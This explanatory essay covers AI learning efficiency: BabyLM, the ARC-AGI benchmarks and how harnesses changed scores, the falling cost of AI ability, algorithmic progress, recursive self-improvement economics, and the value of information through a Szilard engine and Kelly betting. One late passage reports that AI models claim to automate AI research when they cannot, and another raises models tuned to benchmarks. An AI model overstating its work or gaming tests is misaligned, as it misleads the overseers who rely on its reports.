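The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used this ceiling in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) to argue that the genome can't specify the brain's wiring directly. He assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Naming one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

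$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

about 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold. A tiny roundworm that biologists often study has only 302 neurons and around 7,000 connections. Its wiring list would need under 60,000 bits, which would easily fit in its genome of about 200 million.

The human genome can therefore only contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests it may be useful, because rules compressed that far have to work in many situations. He also argues that most animal behaviour comes from circuits present at birth. In his view, training has to give an artificial network what people get from both evolution and childhood learning.

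Counting the genome as part of a child's data would narrow the gap but not close it. The larger Pythia model encodes text at about three bits per token. At that rate, the 84 million words a child hears amount to about $3.4 \times 10^8$ bits, and the genome could hold 18 times as much. Qwen3's training text amounts to about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bits, which is some 16,000 times the genome and the child's words combined.

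That comparison treats a bit of genome like a bit of text, which probably understates the genome's contribution. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to keep the useful bits, whereas most of the bits in text are noise to any learner. Whatever children inherit that makes them learn so quickly fits into less than a gigabyte, which is encouraging for AI developers, although they still have to find it.

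### Training on a child's ration of words

BabyLM removes the difference in volume by limiting everyone to the same number of words, up to 100 million in its "Strict" track and up to 10 million in its "Strict-Small" track. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the other main rules: a model may go through its text ten times, and there is no limit on computation. The text isn't quite what a child hears. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first competition's text was developmentally plausible, and the rest came from other high-quality collections.

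One of the tests, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. In 2023, the organizers reported that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn much of English grammar from a childhood's worth of words. The competition mainly tested grammar and simple understanding, so it provides little evidence that a machine could learn medicine or programming from as few words.

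After the 2024 competition, the organizers also found a strong positive relationship between the FLOP that entrants used and their average scores. The 2025 winner on the 10-million-word track learned by predicting hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces that the 2026 competition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

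A good score with so little text depends heavily on the model's prior. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model with a realistic childhood's input is "dominated by its inductive bias", which includes its architecture, its starting weights and the method that adjusts them. The no free lunch theorems give reason to expect this. Doing well in BabyLM is partly a matter of finding better assumptions, which may differ from those children have.

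Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how far computation can replace data when a developer has a fixed amount of text and as much computing power as it likes. They worked with 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, not much more than a child hears. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helps at first, but eventually the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. They made two main changes:

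1. They strengthened weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero and discourages memorizing. The best setting was 30 times the usual one.
2. They trained several models independently on the same text and averaged their predictions, so that the models' separate mistakes partly cancelled out.

With both changes, they estimated that a developer with unlimited computation could match the baseline method using 5.17 times less data. They extrapolated this figure from trends in model size and the number of models. A single model one-eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the gain from averaging. In a separate test on mathematical text, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as continuing to train.

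A factor of 5.17 is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the gap between Qwen3 and a child is 5.5. It would still matter a lot to a company running out of text, because it would make 36 trillion tokens as useful as 186 trillion. Kim and colleagues' trends predict that the gain will persist with more data, but 36 trillion tokens is 180,000 times as many as they used.

Later work makes the usual forecasts for this situation look less reliable. The standard formula for choosing a model's size, known as Chinchilla, adds a penalty for a small model to a penalty for limited data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that this formula fits poorly when data are scarce and computation is plentiful, and that a formula in which the two penalties interact fits better. The paper also studies hiding random parts of the input while the model learns to predict the next token, a simple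 way to use extra computation on the same text.

### Skill relative to priors and experience

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with enormous amounts of practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. At an hour per game, a person would need 5,000 years to play as many. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the definition is

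$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

He measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task. *Priors* are the share of that program supplied by the learner's starting state. *Experience* is the sum of what the learner could learn about the rest of the program from each piece of data. *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the program still missing for someone who knows only the shortest program that handles the training examples.

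Suppose two learners reach the same skill, and each starts with a tenth of the solution. One absorbs the remaining nine-tenths after seeing it once, so its priors and experience add up to 1. The other needs to see it ten times, for a total of 9.1. By Chollet's definition, the first learner is about nine times as intelligent on this task.

Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet therefore built a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He wanted to give people and machines the same priors and very little experience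 of each rule.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses harder puzzles of the same kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the yearly ARC Prize contest, where programs run without internet access, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the 2026 score. Skill at these puzzles doesn't depend entirely on size, since Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

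### Counting actions in games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, and has to discover both by playing (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize team hoped the new benchmark's score would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

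The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If people typically finish level $l$ in $h_l$ actions and the AI takes $a_l$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right\}.$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25% of the credit. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI that takes 100 actions on a level that people finish in 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. Thinking carries no penalty, however long it takes, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

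Every game is solvable by at least some people, though not necessarily by everyone. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical person's performance.

The best model scored about 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March. The models were mostly failing to finish levels, although an AI that finished every level with 14 times as many actions as people would get the same score. In one of the public games, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level by July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude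 Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, followed by Opus 5 with 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 62.7% in September.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra played with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes, so Astra has to reconstruct its reasoning from them after every move. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories using OpenAI's own method.

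*Schema* (2026) puts the number of games in this test set at 55. Dividing the cost of each run by 55 gives the cost per game:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness: score | Cost per game | Provider Adapter: score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Lower-scoring runs also cost more in the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves.

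ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $342 per game, about 19 times what a person earned for a completed game. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity. Comparing that with Astra's $342 would be misleading, because Astra's price also covers chips, staff and any profit.

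The Standard harness is the fairer test for comparing companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

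That article compares GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% with the 38.3% that OpenAI measured using its own settings. The two scores probably come from different sets of games. OpenAI described the improvement as a tripling, and 38.3% is about three times Sol's 13.3% on the 25 public games but about five times its 7.8% on the games ARC Prize keeps private.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, raised Sol's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing its weights. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The result is self-reported, and any game that scored below 80 was run again at a higher setting, with the better score kept. Even so, models that scored badly on the official test probably already had much of the ability these games require.

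The newest scores are higher again. Faisal's report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December gives these for the latest models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Experience before the first move

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Scores are capped at 115% per level, so they don't reflect most of this lead. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after learning to win.

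By Chollet's definition, this score covers only part of the calculation, because it counts Astra's experience within each game but not its training. People also bring earlier experience, including years of video games for some, but it amounts to far less than trillions of tokens.

A model may also have trained on tasks much like the test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and suggests that practice on similar puzzles could explain part of its improvement on that test. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell from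 his test what data Anthropic used.

The distinction may matter less for forecasting what AI will be able to do than for defining intelligence. Because a company can copy a trained model, one that needs 300,000 times a child's words in training can still use fewer resources per task than a child across millions of later tasks, provided those tasks are similar enough to its training data. ARC-AGI-3 covers only a narrow range of such tasks. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

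## The falling cost of a fixed level of AI ability

Doing the same work with AI gets cheaper every year. Estimates of the yearly fall in price range from less than a factor of two to a factor of 900, mainly because they differ in what they count as the same work.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tracked how fast the price per token of matching leading models' earlier scores fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch was less sure that they would continue.

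Token prices can mislead because newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold but the model writes five times as many tokens, the answer is only eight times cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. It found that the cost of a given score in science, maths or programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On the science questions alone, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The paper's data start later than Epoch's, so they miss the early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also cover almost ten times as many models per benchmark. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate of 13-fold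 a year, based on the cost of completing tasks.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much smaller figure. He estimated each model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks, then calculated how list prices changed for models of equal ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the ability scores gave yearly declines between 29% and 59%.

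The gap is partly because Epoch and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest models that reach a given score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even the lowest price among the more capable half of models (by the standard of January 2025) fell by only 37% a year. The period matters too, since Zhu's index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

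Official price statistics could miss most of the decline. Suppose a model sells for $3 per million tokens all year, and a more capable model is released at the same price. Buyers can now get more for their $3, but an index that tracks each model's own price records no change. Zhu found that this kind of index fell by only 7% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the same approach for software in its consumer price index.

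Zhu's data didn't establish that the price of a completed task fell. But he had only one measurement of models' token use, from mid-2026, and it covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's 13-fold estimate, so his result is not evidence against that estimate.

The price of a fixed ability can fall while the best models get more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and that about half the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices for cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models showed almost no trend.

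The philosopher Toby Ord expects the cost of a model's reasoning to remain a burden, because a company trains a model once but pays for its reasoning every time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden may be temporary, because the cost of reaching any given ability falls so quickly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, looked only at tasks that AI could complete for less than a set fraction of the cost of human labour, and found that progress was just as fast with this limit. But models still fail most long tasks, and the ones they complete are probably the cheaper ones.

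### Four reasons for lower prices

Prices can fall because of better chips, better algorithms, smaller profit margins, or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues started with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost of the hardware, so shrinking profit margins can't explain much of the fall. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year, which they attributed to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this factor.

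This remainder includes everything except chips and margins, so better training data and distillation count as algorithms. It could also include some hardware progress. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent studies, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Measuring hardware progress only in FLOP would count the difference as algorithmic progress.

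Distillation reduces the computation needed to copy an ability much more than the computation needed to reach it for the first time. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT, but its training took only 3% as much computation. A developer who already has BERT needs only that 3%, while one who starts with nothing has to train both models and needs 103%. It makes sense to leave out the large model's training if a company has already done it and millions of people use the small model, but a forecast of the computation needed for the next, more capable model has to include it.

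### How to estimate algorithmic efficiency

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency concern training. They compare how many FLOP developers needed in different years to reach the same ability. Anson Ho reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and describes two methods:

1. Researchers pick a score and draw a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least training computation. If the record falls from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP in a year, efficiency has grown tenfold.
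2. Researchers fit a formula in which ability depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency and training computation. They then calculate how much extra computation would have had the same effect as a year of better software.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and others applied the second method to models from 2012 to 2023 and found a gain of about 3-fold a year. This estimate covered only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The formula assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Ho accepts that this is false and reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

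*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, applies the first method to models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. Each level of ability has its own line. The median line implies a 16-fold gain a year, and an average with weights chosen by the researcher implies 57-fold. The lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and the steepest covers less than seven months. The researcher forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

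The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because the two studies measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers can catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. They can distil the leader's model, and they know the goal is achievable. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong, a critic adds that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training. Models that reason at length also move some of the computation from training to use, which this method doesn't count. The critic still thinks 3-fold is too low for catching up.

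Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and other colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from using a few old ones at a larger scale.

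Gundlach and colleagues' experiments account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a factor of 2,700 depended on scale, which leaves a scale-independent gain of about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9% a year. But the calculation extrapolates to about $10^{23}$ FLOP from experiments that used at most about $10^{18}$.

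Better data probably explains much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's training about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho doubts that changes in the networks themselves could account for a factor that large. His best guess for all stages of training is still 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says the interval might change from day to day.

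### Is there a minimum amount of computation?

Every working system gives an upper limit on the computation its abilities require. A lower limit is much harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every method that uses less computation, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Mathematicians have proved minimum amounts of computation for some precisely defined problems. A shuffled pack of 32 cards can be in any of $32!$ orders, and comparing two cards provides at most one bit of information. Any method that sorts the pack by comparing cards therefore needs at least $\lceil \log_2 32! \rceil = 118$ comparisons in the worst case. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess extended to boards of any size, the time a program needs to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their theorem gives no minimum for the ordinary board, or for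 a program like AlphaZero that plays extremely well but not perfectly.

No known theorem gives a useful minimum for writing software, doing research or general intelligence. The first difficulty is defining the task. A fixed benchmark is precise enough, but its minimum is trivial. GPQA Diamond, a standard set of science questions, has 198 questions with four options each, so a 396-bit list of answers is enough for a perfect score. To exclude such a list, the definition has to cover new questions and specify which ones. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) makes some progress by defining the minimum number of tokens needed to do a task to a required standard with the help of a language model, but the definition alone doesn't give a number for any real job.

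A learner has to read its training examples, so the lower bounds on the number of examples also imply a minimum amount of computation. This limit is very weak because training performs a great many operations for each example. Nobody knows, then, whether today's best methods use ten times the necessary computation or a billion times. This is why Forethought had to rely on judgement for more than half of the 12 orders of magnitude it expected from better software.

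### Reinvesting intelligence in better AI

If AI systems can do AI research, they may be able to lower their own cost. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what return an AI would get from using its cognitive work to improve itself. Each improvement would lead to a larger one if the return were high, but improvements would dwindle if it were low.

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this version, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $R$ is research effort:

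$$\text{growth rate of } A = c\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling $A$ then lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$ and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. The result depends on whether the returns parameter $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above or below one. If $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the model gives:

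| Returns, $r$ | Time for the second doubling | Time for a gain of about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 10 months | 4.7 years |

With $r$ at 1.3, efficiency would become infinite after about 5.3 years. No real system can be infinitely efficient, so the model must break down before then.

Epoch AI notes that published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of one. Many assume that efficiency triples each year, which may be too low, and a higher rate would raise $r$. But they also ignore gains that depend on scale, which might stop if a laboratory couldn't get more chips. The speed of progress doesn't show whether $r$ exceeds one either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and points out that a system can cross it before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be fast for other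 reasons without the system crossing it.

### Measuring the feedback

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much the existing feedback contributes. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The feedback sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

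The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, so this ratio is 1. The last factor is how much ability improves with efficiency. They estimate it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle factor is how much each extra point increases research effort, and it has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, just enough for efficiency to double again in the same time.

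They estimate the actual increase at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, which is 9% per point compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

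Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger. Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If it grows 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% and the engineers' answers would put Anthropic above it. If efficiency grows 2.2-fold a year, the threshold rises to 21%. If efficiency on a fixed number of chips would grow only by the 9% a year that doesn't depend on scale, each point would have to multiply research effort by about seven.

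The fourfold gain is also uncertain, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Two of them work at METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold even if Ho's guess is right. But an average over 16 points would hide any recent jump in the value of each point.

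The laboratories have published other signs that AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

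None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and a share that grows 100-fold may have started close to zero. The laboratories are also buying far more chips, but the condition for self-sustaining feedback assumes that they stop adding them. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

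Outside tests support a more cautious view. In October 2026, Epoch's David Owen and Lynette Bye wrote that AI cannot yet automate AI research, "but it will claim otherwise". The following month, Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks came from a research institute rather than an AI laboratory, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the models can improve AI.

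Even if the feedback crosses the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Suppose training depends on two processes that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However much that one improves, the total can't fall below 50 hours, so the gain is at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts, especially in work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. AI might then get much better at optimizing software without improving as much at the other work people do.

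## What a bit of information is worth: an engine and a gambler

A forecaster has to estimate what a machine's answer is worth as well as what it takes to produce it. Comparing superintelligence to perpetual motion might suggest that if every bit requires a minimum amount of energy, that minimum might also limit the bit's value. Two simple cases, an engine and a gambler, allow an exact test because each has a formula for the most that a bit can yield.

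### An engine with one molecule

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon to a box that holds a single gas molecule. *The Physics of Maxwell's demon and information* (2007) describes the cycle:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, looks to see which half the molecule is in, and records the answer, which takes one bit.
2. It attaches a weight to the partition, so that the partition will lift the weight as it moves towards the empty half.
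3. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and slowly pushes it to the far wall. Heat from the room replaces the energy the molecule loses, and the molecule has the whole box to itself again.

The expansion reverses the piston stroke that erases a one-particle memory cell, so it yields the work that the stroke requires, $k_B T \ln 2$, or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 kelvin. The demon would have to run about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ cycles a second to produce 100 watts.

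So far, the demon has turned heat from the room entirely into work, but its memory still holds the record. Erasing it for the next cycle takes at least Landauer's minimum, which is also $k_B T \ln 2$. *The physics of forgetting* credits Bennett with seeing that this uses up all the work the engine gained.

*Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) describes Bennett's answer as widely accepted, but reports Kastner's argument that quantum uncertainty is what actually protects the second law. *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) objects that the usual account leaves out resetting the piston. The two objections differ on what offsets the work the demon extracts, but in both, as in Bennett's answer, the demon gains no net work.

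An unreliable measurement yields less work. Suppose the demon's reading is right 60% of the time. The mutual information between the reading and the molecule's position is

$$1 + 0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.4 \log_2 0.4 \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}.$$

According to *Analogy between gambling and measurement-based work extraction* (Vinkler, Permuter and Merhav, 2014), the demon should now stop the partition when the favoured side fills 60% of the box. If the reading was right, the engine yields $k_B T \ln(0.6/0.5)$, or $0.182\,k_B T$. If it was wrong, the demon has to put in $0.223\,k_B T$. The average gain is $0.020\,k_B T$, which is 0.029 times the yield of a full bit. The record still fills one bit of memory, so erasing it takes about 34 times as much work as the engine gained.

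### A gambler with a private wire

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before they become public. The teams are evenly matched, so bets pay even money and each result is one bit. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets everything and doubles his money each time, so after ten games he has 1,024 times his original fortune.

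If the wire is right only 60% of the time, staking everything still gives the highest average fortune, which grows by 20% per bet. But that average comes entirely from the few gamblers who win every bet. After 20 bets, only about one in 27,000 has any money left.

Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. If the tip is right with probability $q$ and the gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of his money, the average number of doublings per bet is

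$$G = q \log_2(1+f) + (1-q)\log_2(1-f).$$

$G$ is highest when $f = 2q - 1$. With a 60% tip, the gambler should stake a fifth of his fortune, and $G$ is then 0.029, which equals the mutual information between the tip and the result. His fortune grows by about 2% per bet. Kelly proved that whenever the track takes no cut, a tip raises the highest possible growth rate by exactly the mutual information, though a gambler who uses the tip badly gains less.

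The game with 32 cards works the same way. Suppose a bookmaker pays $32 for each dollar bet on the right card, and a friend tells the player the suit, which is two bits of information. The player spreads his money equally over the eight cards of that suit. One of them wins and pays 32 times an eighth of his money, so he ends up with four times what he started with, one doubling for each bit.

The payoff depends heavily on whether the gambler can reinvest. *The Kelly Criterion* describes a player with $100 who bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If he stakes one dollar on each of 300 tosses, he can expect to win about $60. If he stakes a fifth of his money each time, his fortune will typically reach about $42,000. Kelly himself mentions a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and won't let him bet his winnings, so even a perfect wire would earn him only a dollar a week.

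### No exchange rate

Each win multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.182 and −0.223, the same numbers as in the engine. Vinkler and colleagues show that the logarithm of the gambler's capital follows exactly the same equation as the engine's work divided by $k_B T$, though they leave out the cost of erasing the records. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (Arcos, Faist and colleagues, 2025) stresses that work adds up from one cycle to the next, while capital multiplies. A bit therefore adds a fixed amount of energy in the engine but multiplies the gambler's existing capital.

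| | Certain tip (1 bit) | Tip that is right 60% of the time (0.029 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine at 300 kelvin, before erasure | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 8 × 10⁻²³ joules |
| Typical growth of a $100 fortune | $100 | $2 |
| Typical growth of a $1 million fortune | $1 million | $20,000 |

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy from one bit is worth about $8 \times 10^{-29}$ dollars. A gambler with a single dollar can earn about $10^{28}$ times as much from the same bit, so physics does not fix what a bit is worth. The energy needed to erase a bit limits its value in the engine because the engine produces energy, which the second law governs. The gambler also has to erase his records eventually, but that has no noticeable effect on his profits, which are limited by his capital, the odds and other people's willingness to bet against him. He would run out of people to bet against long before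 forty certain tips at even odds turned his dollar into $1.1 trillion.

A good prior can be worth as much as a measurement. In the engine that Arcos and colleagues describe, a referee puts the molecule in one half or the other at random, and the player moves the partition without looking. If she knows that the referee chooses the left half 60% of the time, she can extract the same $0.020\,k_B T$ per cycle as the demon with the unreliable reading. If she is overconfident and moves the partition as if the figure were 80%, she loses an average of $0.085\,k_B T$ per cycle. A gambler who overestimates his tips in the same way will stake 60% of his money each time, and his fortune will shrink by about 8% per bet.

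### When everyone gains

Kelly's gambler creates no wealth. If the track keeps nothing for itself, it pays the winners out of what the losers staked, so the wire only transfers money from the other bettors to the gambler. If everyone had the wire, everyone would back the winner and get back exactly what they had staked. Private tips can still help other people indirectly, by making the public odds a better forecast. Kelly notes that when the odds on a horse are too generous, extra bets bring them down, and he suspects that something similar happens in the stock market.

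Information makes people better off as a group when it leads to a choice that produces more in total. Suppose a farmer can plant rice, which yields ten tonnes in a wet year and two in a dry one, or millet, which yields four tonnes in a wet year and six in a dry one. If both kinds of year are equally likely, rice is the better choice and yields six tonnes on average. A perfect forecast, which is one bit, lets him plant rice in wet years and millet in dry ones, for an average of eight. The general rule is

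$$\text{value of information} = \text{best average result with it} - \text{best average result without it},$$

which here is two tonnes. On a farm 100 times as large, the same bit is worth 200 tonnes. A thousand farms can also use copies of one forecast, while a thousand gamblers with the same wire would have to share the losers' money. But if millet yielded only one tonne in a dry year, the farmer would plant rice whatever the forecast, and the bit would be worth nothing.

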